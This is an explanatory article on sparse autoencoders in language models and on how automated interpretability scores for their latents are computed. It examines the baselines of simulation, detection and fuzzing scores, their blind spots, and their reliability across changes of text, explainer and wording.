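# What automated interpretability scores measure about sparse autoencoder latents

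## Sparse autoencoders and the need to label their latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large set. Each component, or latent, ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or a string of DNA letters. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does from the computations inside it. Because a single SAE can have millions of latents, people can't name them all by hand, so language models name most of them. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of what they share. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent will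 be active on other text. The accuracy of those predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model's basic task is to predict the next token. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the information at each position separately. It consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. At any point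 in the stack, the model's state at one token is a list of numbers called the activation vector.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the running total the name residual stream and described it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. If $h_0$ is the token's embedding, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

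$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{attention output}_k + \text{MLP output}_k).$$

Each layer reads from this sum and adds its own result to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Everything in it, including $h_0$, stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation vector from the middle of a model can therefore contain the results of a lot of computation as well as a simple trace of the token the model has just read.

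Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons have written to the residual stream for every dimension it has, because each MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons in a network can be understood by noting what they respond to, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. There is even less reason to interpret the residual stream one coordinate at a time, because nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate more meaningful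 than another. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It assumes that a network represents properties of its input, such as "this text is French", as directions in the space of activation vectors. These properties are called features, and each activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are *almost* at right angles. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, though with some interference, since each active feature looks like a faint activation of others. The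 interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely present together.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the trained network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

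*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that stores two features in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A positive $h$ means that the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. This reading fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$. For $p = 0.01$, that is one input in ten thousand, and the reading recovers about 99 per cent of each feature's variance. A linear reading recovers half, however rare the features are. The first reading does better because it includes a step that sets negative values to zero, which SAEs also have.

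Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in real language models as a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons on their own do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to its neurons. Every neuron then responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a toy calculation for one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to only one feature and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

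According to Barez and colleagues, methods built to undo superposition can also produce interpretable components when there is no superposition. Interpretable latents are therefore weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis.

### What an SAE computes

If activation vectors are sums of a few feature directions out of a great many, one can try to recover the directions by looking for a set that reconstructs a large collection of vectors with only a few active at a time. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap, scalable way of doing it. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries and computes

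$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. It produces a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, with $M$ usually much larger than $n$, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. The second is the decoder, which builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. In the earliest version $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

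$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Designers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the directions to compensate, without becoming any sparser.

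Later designs mostly differ in how they enforce sparsity. TopK SAEs keep the $K$ largest values for each vector and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and penalise the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. Researchers typically study SAEs with between 20 and 200 active latents per token.

Each latent has two sets of weights. Its encoder row determines when it fires: the SAE multiplies the activation vector by that row, adds a bias, and gives the latent a positive value only if the result is high enough. Its decoder column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. In *Gemma Scope*, the row and column start out equal, but training can make them differ. A description of the text on which a latent is active describes the encoder's behavior. Any effect of the latent on the rest of the model has to go through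 the decoder direction, because changing the latent's value moves the activation vector only along that direction.

Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for whatever the network itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the first a "latent" to keep the two meanings separate. The distinction matters here because the dispute is over whether latents are the network's features.

The Arabic-script latent found by Bricken and colleagues is an example of a good latent. They collected activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer on 8 billion tokens, then trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on those vectors. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated this latent and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron was nearly as specific to Arabic script.

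The loss function depends only on $x$ and the SAE's own quantities, not on the model's next-token prediction or the later layers that will read $x$. Training therefore favours latents that help reconstruct activation vectors while keeping few latents active, whether or not anything downstream responds to their directions. Some of the regularity in those vectors comes from what the network has learned to compute, and some may come from the text itself. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2023, noting that latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", and tested for downstream effects separately. When they set the Arabic-script latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Because SAE training had not used such effects, this was independent evidence that the latent mattered to the model. However, the evidence applied only to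 that latent, which they had picked partly because it was easy to analyse.

### Why language models write the labels, and what the scores are for

Training an SAE produces two large matrices but doesn't label the latents. A team could label a few thousand latents by reading the passages that activate them, but dictionaries soon became too large for this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which first appeared in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, has more than 30 million latents in all, with about a million in the largest SAE. At one minute per latent, labelling that collection would take half a million hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large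 Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) put the cost of labelling a million latents with an open language model at $200.

Automated labels vary in quality, and scores can be used to sort them. Some latents have no simple description, and Paulo and colleagues expect labels for these latents to score low, so that users searching the labels can ignore them. Scores also help in tuning the labelling procedure. An explainer given only a latent's strongest activations tends to write a label that is too narrow, while one given examples from the whole range may write something too vague to be useful. Without a score, it would be hard to tell which choice of examples works better.

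The same scores, averaged over many latents, are used to grade the SAE itself. SAE designers need such a grade because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included automated interpretability as one of eight measures in *SAEBench*, a test suite they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The average score generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They read this as a sign that larger dictionaries contain more interpretable latents, and they may be right. But larger dictionaries also tend to split broad latents into narrow ones, and Barez and colleagues note that some of these only detect one word wherever it occurs. Such latents are very easy to describe, which could also raise the average score.

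Such grades influence which designs researchers pursue. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), SAEBench is now the de facto standard, and researchers justify new designs by small gains on its measures, after which others build on the winner. *CE-Bench* (2025), a rival benchmark, treats SAEBench's results as the ground truth that its own rankings should match. If a measure rewards the wrong thing, researchers put their effort into the wrong designs.

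The automated interpretability score varies little between runs. Chanin computed it five times on one *Gemma Scope* SAE with different random seeds and got an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a gap of 0.016 between two single runs is enough to count as a real difference. It is harder to check whether the score measures the right thing. For several other measures, Chanin could use artificial data with known features to test whether better SAEs scored higher. Chanin could not test the automated score this way because it requires natural-language text, which the artificial data lack.

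The most ambitious use of the scores is as evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. Researchers tend to write as though it has. Templeton and colleagues, for example, describe "extracting" interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which implies that the features were already there. High scores are evidence that latents are interpretable, but much less direct evidence that the model had those features before the SAE was trained. Bricken and colleagues were more careful and left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They did find a close counterpart of the Arabic-script latent in a second model trained from a different random start, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two latents' activations. However, Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train an SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random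 seed, often fewer than half of the latents recur, which makes it hard to see how both dictionaries could be the list of features the network contains.

Bricken and colleagues proposed three conditions for a useful decomposition. First, we can describe when each latent is active. Second, we can describe how changing the latent affects later layers, in a way that fits the first description. Third, the latents together account for much of what the layer does. The common automated scores test only the first condition. A latent could meet it and fail the second, since Shi and colleagues note that a network need not use a feature that words describe well. A high score therefore leaves open what we have learned about the network beyond what was already in the text.

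## How the scores are computed

All the automated scores start from a record of where a latent fires. Researchers run a large body of text through the language model, pass the activation vectors from one layer to the SAE, and store every latent's value at every token. The explainer and the scorer then use separate sets of passages, and a short program compares the scorer's predictions with the stored values. The language model under study is needed only to create the record, because the later steps use only the text and the stored values.

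### From activations to a description

Paulo and colleagues collect activations on 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text. The choice of text limits which latents can be scored. In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 per cent never fired on this sample, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1 per cent never fired.

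For each latent, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B, an open model) receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the latent fired, and a list after each passage gives the activation strengths. The explainer's task is to write one short description of what the passages have in common. Because the passages are short, Paulo and colleagues expect poor descriptions of latents that depend on longer stretches of text. Prompting the explainer to reason step by step made almost no difference to the scores, and descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's.

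The explainer can also receive information about how the latent affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues listed the tokens that each latent makes most and least likely to come next. This can make a description more precise, but the scores below measure only how well the description matches where the latent fires.

### Simulation

The oldest of these scores comes from work on neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then simulate them. Given a description and a passage, the scorer predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the true activations are $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and the predictions are $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the simulation score is their Pearson correlation:

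$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions are correct except for their scale, and a description with no information about the neuron should score about 0.

Suppose that a latent's true activations on ten tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 0, and that the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0. It has found both firing tokens and added a false alarm on the sixth. The means are 1.6 and 3, the top of the fraction comes to 112, and the two sums under the roots are 104.4 and 210, so

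$$r = \frac{112}{\sqrt{104.4 \times 210}} \approx 0.76.$$

Without the false alarm, the score would have been 0.99, because predicting 10 for both firing tokens, when the true values are 9 and 7, barely lowers the score. If the scorer had avoided the false alarm but missed the seventh token, the score would again have been 0.76.

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real, and recall is the share of real firings that the scorer predicts. For a latent that is either on or off and fires rarely, the correlation between predicted and real firings is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$. This formula treats false alarms and misses alike, so any leaning towards one or the other must come from the choice of test passages.

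High simulation scores were rare for neurons. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported a score of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give an average of 0.147 for the neurons of one layer. They also describe an ablation score, which puts the predicted activations into the network and compares its output with the original output. Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation.

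Bricken and colleagues adapted simulation to SAE latents. For each latent, Claude wrote a description from 49 examples, then predicted activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each, a total of 540 predictions. They scored these predictions with the Spearman correlation, which applies the same formula to the values' ranks. The Spearman correlation is also 0.76 in the ten-token example, and the two correlations gave almost identical distributions across their latents. Sometimes Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0. The correlation is then undefined because the formula divides zero by zero, so they recorded a score of 0.

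Simulation is slow because the scorer has to make a separate prediction for each token. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents costs $18,700 if the model writes out its predictions token by token. A faster version costs $3,600, but it needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to its prompt tokens, which companies selling access to the leading closed models did not provide.

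### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact activation strengths is mostly unnecessary. An SAE latent is zero on nearly all text, so most of its variance lies in whether it fires. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that separates text where the latent fires from text where it doesn't.

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five passages at a time, with nothing marked, and answers 1 or 0 for each: does the latent fire anywhere in this passage? Paulo and colleagues test each latent on 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages. The detection score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of both kinds, this is the same as balanced accuracy:

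$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct on firing}}{\text{all firing}} + \frac{\text{correct on non-firing}}{\text{all non-firing}}\right).$$

A scorer that always answers "yes", always answers "no" or tosses a coin gets 0.5 on average.

Fuzzing works the same way, except that the passages contain marked tokens and the scorer has to judge whether the marks are right. The research group EleutherAI described an early version of the pipeline in a July 2024 post. To make a wrongly marked passage, EleutherAI takes a passage on which the latent fires and marks random tokens on which the latent doesn't fire, as many as a correctly marked passage has on average. Each latent gets 50 correctly marked and 20 wrongly marked passages. A scorer that always answered "yes" would be right 71 per cent of the time, so EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, which would give that scorer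 0.5.

When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random descriptions, the median score was close to chance, at 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing. With real descriptions of latents in Gemma 2 9B, the medians were about 0.75. Half of the latents had detection scores between roughly 0.63 and 0.85. Scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

Fuzzing may not work as intended. In EleutherAI's first tests, the scorer failed to recognise the wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random tokens. The group suspected that the task was too hard for the model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a 2026 comparison of scoring methods, also finds that fuzzing is unreliable, and that detection is the most stable method.

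### Surprisal and embedding

Two further scores of Paulo and colleagues do without yes-or-no answers. Surprisal uses a language model that has had no training in following instructions, and measures how much a description $z$ helps it predict a passage $x$:

$$V(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0).$$

Here $z_0$ is a stock description, "Various unrelated sentences". If the description $z$ is good, $V$ should be higher for passages on which the latent fires. The surprisal score is the probability that a randomly chosen firing passage has a higher $V$ than a randomly chosen non-firing one. This probability is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one.

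The embedding score uses a small model to turn the description and each passage into vectors. The cosine similarity between the two vectors replaces $V$, and the score is again the AUROC. Scoring 100,000 latents this way costs about $50. The median score was just under 0.7 for real descriptions and 0.51 for random ones. Using a model with 7 billion parameters instead of 400 million did not improve the scores much, though Paulo and colleagues say they did not look into this very far. They also propose an intervention score, which concerns a latent's effect on the language model's output.

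### Which passages to test on

A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 will probably not fire in any of a hundred random passages. Every method therefore adds passages where the latent fires, and needs a way to choose them.

Bills and colleagues tested descriptions on a mix of random passages and those with the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues object that, for a sparse latent, this tests only whether the description can tell strong activations from zero. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their strongest examples but have several at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues therefore take half of their 60 test examples from across the whole range of activation strengths. Another ten are random, and in the last twenty the tokens that most activate the latent appear in other contexts. Paulo and colleagues divide each latent's activations into ten equal groups by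 strength and take ten passages from each.

The scores also depend on which examples the explainer sees. One latent in the work of Paulo and colleagues fires on "buffer" and related words. When the explainer saw only the examples that activated this latent most strongly, it described buffers as things that separate or protect, and the description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. With a latent for leftover food, the strongest examples produced the better description, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range produced a vague remark about prepositions, articles and words of possession, which scored 0.57 and 0.54.

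Descriptions written from the whole range of activations score higher on average, partly because they are tested on passages chosen the same way as the ones the explainer saw. If Paulo and colleagues had tested only on the strongest activations, the narrow description of the "buffer" latent would have scored well.

One might hope to remove such effects by weighting the test passages according to how often they occur in ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues tried this. Each token from a random example gets a weight of 1. Each token from the $k$-th band of activation strengths gets the weight

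$$w_k = d \times p_k,$$

where $d$ is the latent's density, the share of all tokens on which it fires, and $p_k$ is the share of its firings that fall in that band. Statistically this is the correct adjustment, but it makes the test nearly useless. Typical densities run from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$. The ten random examples have 90 tokens with a total weight of 90. The other fifty have 450 tokens, and with a density of $10^{-3}$ their total weight cannot exceed 0.45. At least 99.5 per cent of the weight thus falls on text where the latent almost never fires.

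A scorer can then do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and the best descriptions rule out as much text as possible. Even a low rate of false alarms can lower the score sharply. If a latent has a density of $10^{-4}$ and its description matches every firing but also 1 per cent of the remaining tokens, only about one in a hundred of the predicted firings is real, and by the square-root rule the correlation is about 0.1. When Bricken and colleagues applied the weights, many latents' scores fell to nearly zero.

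Scores are easy to overrate when they aren't weighted by how often the latent fires. Suppose a scorer is right on 90 per cent of firing passages and 90 per cent of non-firing ones, for a detection score of 0.9. If the latent fires in one passage in a thousand, it will fire on fewer than 1 per cent of the passages the scorer picks out of ordinary text. The detection score measures how well the description would do if the latent fired on half of all passages.

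### The SAEBench version

SAEBench has its own form of detection, which Karvonen and colleagues run on 1,000 latents per SAE and 2 million tokens of text, with GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) applies SAEBench to 90 SAEs and describes its detection steps.

For each latent, the program cuts windows of 21 tokens from the text. Twelve surround the latent's strongest activations. Seven more come from the remaining activations, with stronger ones more likely to be chosen. Ten are random. The explainer sees ten of the strongest windows and five of the seven others, with the firing tokens marked. The scorer gets the remaining two of each kind and the ten random windows, shuffled and unmarked, and lists those on which it expects the latent to fire. A window counts as firing if the latent exceeds 1 per cent of its maximum on any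 token in it. With $y_m$ as the true answer for window $m$ and $\hat y_m$ as the scorer's, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{14} \sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_m = y_m].$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is plain accuracy, without balancing, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it. The latent usually fires in only four of the fourteen windows, so a scorer that always answers "no", without reading the description, gets all ten random windows right and scores $10/14 \approx 0.71$.

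A typical result looks less impressive against that baseline. The *Gemma Scope* SAE on which Chanin repeated the test averaged 0.839, or about 11.7 correct windows out of 14. If the scorer gets all the random windows right, it finds only 1.7 of the four firing windows, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.72. If it finds all four, it wrongly flags more than two of the ten random windows, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.89. The published average doesn't show whether the descriptions miss most of what the latents respond to or cover all of it.

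The baseline also depends on how often a latent fires. A latent active on 5 per cent of tokens will fire in about two thirds of random windows, so always answering "no" scores about 0.24 and always answering "yes" about 0.76. Scores are therefore not quite comparable between an SAE with many frequently active latents and one with few.

### Errors that the scores do not catch

EleutherAI uses a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" to illustrate the weaknesses of scoring. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A description could also have the right context but the wrong token, such as "'don't' or 'won't' before 'stop'".

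Suppose that the test has 100 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires once, always equally strongly, half of the time after "don't" and half after "won't". It also has 100 random passages in which "stop" doesn't occur. For fuzzing, there are 100 passages with the right token marked and 100 with a random wrong one marked. A scorer that applies each description perfectly would produce these scores:

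| Description | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the word "stop" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "don't" or "won't" before "stop" | about 0 | 1 | about 0.5 |

All three scores penalise the narrow description, but none distinguishes the broad description from the correct one, because no test passage uses "stop" in another context. EleutherAI criticises simulation for this and concedes that detection and fuzzing have the same weakness when the non-firing passages are random. The result in that row depends entirely on which non-firing text is used.

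In detection, the scorer judges only whether the latent fires somewhere in a passage, so a description can misidentify the token and still get a perfect score. Fuzzing penalises that mistake because the scorer judges marked tokens, but the scorer can still do well by recognising the marked word and ignoring the context.

Paulo and colleagues found real latents with this pattern. One fires mostly on "is", and its description begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognize the marked words as verbs of that kind. It scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, because such verbs occur in almost any passage. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, which only required recognizing that the marks were on a link, but 0.19 on simulation, which required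 predicting which pieces of the link would activate the latent.

The embedding score can be misleading in a different way. One latent fires on "plus", and its description mentions logical operators and conjunctions. Its simulation score was 0.73 because the scorer could easily pick out the word. Its embedding score was only 0.43 because a sentence about installation costs that contains "plus" has little in common with a description of conjunctions. Another latent, whose description mentions verbs of movement and direction, had an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. The passages did involve movement, but the scorer chose the wrong words.

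Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores, but detection and simulation scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other. Simulation scores were less correlated with embedding scores (0.28) and surprisal scores (0.15). Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the difference between predicting the token and predicting the context, and recommend using more than one score. The correlation between fuzzing and detection may depend on the setup, since EleutherAI's earlier tests on GPT-2 found none when the explainer had seen randomly sampled examples.

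EleutherAI's generation scoring detects descriptions that are too broad. A language model uses the description to write ten passages that should activate the latent, and the researchers count how many do. Given "the word 'stop'", the model might write "the bus stop", which does not activate the latent. In a test of 300 descriptions, a significant fraction produced no text that activated their latents. This could mean that the descriptions left out necessary context, though the model may also have written poor examples. The method misses descriptions that are too narrow, since ten sentences containing "don't stop" would not show that the latent also activates after "won't".

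### Agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The Spearman correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. With so few descriptions, the 95 per cent interval around 0.69 is roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Those three probably do correlate better with human ratings than the other two.

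The raters read a description next to a passage and chose one of four options: the description had nothing to do with the text, was vaguely related to it, was incomplete but present in it, or described the activation of the tokens. Each description's rating is an average over at least five passages, with 700 passages in all. The raters were judging how well a description fits a piece of text, much as the scorer does. A rater who sees "the word 'stop'" beside a passage in which the latent fires on "stop" has little reason to choose anything but the top option. The scale doesn't measure what the network does with the latent. Agreement with these ratings shows that a language model can stand in for a human reader, but it doesn't show whether the raters were asked the right question.

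In Bricken and colleagues' study, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Up to three points were for whether the next tokens that the latent promotes fit the interpretation. This makes the rating closer to a judgement of the latent's role in the network, but all the ratings come from that one researcher.

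More raters would help, but human ratings are noisy even in larger studies. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) planned a study of vision-model neurons with three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, and still expected an error of 20 to 25 per cent in the estimated correlations.

Karvonen and colleagues cite the agreement that Paulo and colleagues found in support of SAEBench's score. But that result was for detection with 200 passages per latent, where the latent fired on half of the passages. SAEBench uses a different scorer and 14 windows, and the latent usually fires on only four of them.

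## How much of a score belongs to the latent

An automated interpretability score depends on the latent and on the body of text, sample of passages, explainer and scorer that researchers choose. It also depends on which wording of the description they keep, out of many that would mean the same. The score is a fact about the latent only to the extent that it stays the same when these choices change.

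### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures what its users want to know. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the theory to language models that act as judges. The paper distinguishes several kinds of validity, including content validity (the measure covers every relevant aspect of what is being measured) and convergent validity (it agrees with other measures of the same thing).

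An unreliable score can't be valid. Suppose that a latent's score is $X = T + E$, where $T$ stays the same on every repetition and $E$ is error unrelated to any property of the latent. Let $R$ be the share of the variance in $X$ across latents that comes from $T$. Then for any other property $Y$, such as the latent's effect on the model's output,

$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \sqrt{R}\;\text{corr}(T, Y).$$

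If $R$ is 0.15, no property can have a correlation above 0.39 with the score.

A score can be reliable without being valid. A latent's index in the dictionary, for example, is perfectly repeatable but doesn't describe the latent. Chanin, who makes the same point about SAE benchmarks, shuffled the decoder directions of a *Gemma Scope* SAE so that each latent added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The automated score stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without disturbing the others, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Repeating the automated scoring would not have revealed the damage, because it doesn't use the decoder.

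### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the latents' true scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's score from run to run. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good.

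Take three latents and two possible second runs:

| | First run | Second run, case A | Second run, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Latent 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Latent 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

To estimate the ICC from $k$ runs, let $B$ be $k$ times the variance of the latents' average scores, and let $W$ be the average variance of a latent's scores across runs. The estimate is $(B - W)/(B + (k-1)W)$. In case A, $B$ is 0.125 and $W$ is 0.003, so the ICC is 0.95. In case B, $B$ is 0.035 and $W$ is 0.063, so the ICC is −0.29. An estimate is negative when the latents' averages vary less than noise alone would produce, and in practice it is treated as zero. The mean score is 0.6 in every run, so case B looks as stable as case A if only the means are compared.

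### Scoring the same latents again

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by Sinie van der Ben and three colleagues at ETH Zürich, reports the most direct test of these scores' reliability. The team used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment. They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage fits the description, and the score is high if the latent activates most strongly on the passages that fit.

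They then varied one choice at a time. The corpus was the Pile (which the SAEs were trained on), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code. To vary the draw, they took five random samples of ten passages from the 100 that activated each latent most strongly, and generated a new description from each sample. The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini. To vary the wording, they compared each description with three paraphrases of it. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

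| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation or detection score. This result may slightly overstate the scores' stability, because Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, but with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini the ICCs were still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. Changing the explainer has a larger effect, though detection scores still agree well. Changing the passages has the largest effect and makes the scores unreliable.

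For one Pythia latent that fires on algebra, the explainer wrote the same description in three of the five draws: "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the description didn't change, the differences in simulation score must come from the test passages or from randomness in the scorer.

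Van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the scorer, but *C²R* (2026), a paper on SAE training, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the scorer. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. The scorer therefore seems to matter much less than the passages, although a correlation does not reflect any shift that affects all latents equally.

### Steady means and unstable rankings

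Across the five draws, Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the ten best latents in one draw had, on average, fewer than one latent in common with the ten best in another. Van der Ben and colleagues measure this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, and compare it with the overlap of two random lists. For simulation, the overlap between draws was 0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus. The means stay stable because some latents' gains cancel others' losses, but those gains and losses change the ranking.

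A good ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten either. When the explainer changed, Pythia's detection scores had an ICC of 0.75, but the published overlap works out to one latent in ten. Ties are a likely reason. The detection test used ten firing and ten non-firing passages, so scores move in steps of 0.05. The standard deviation across latents in this experiment was also about 0.05, so many latents must have had the same score.

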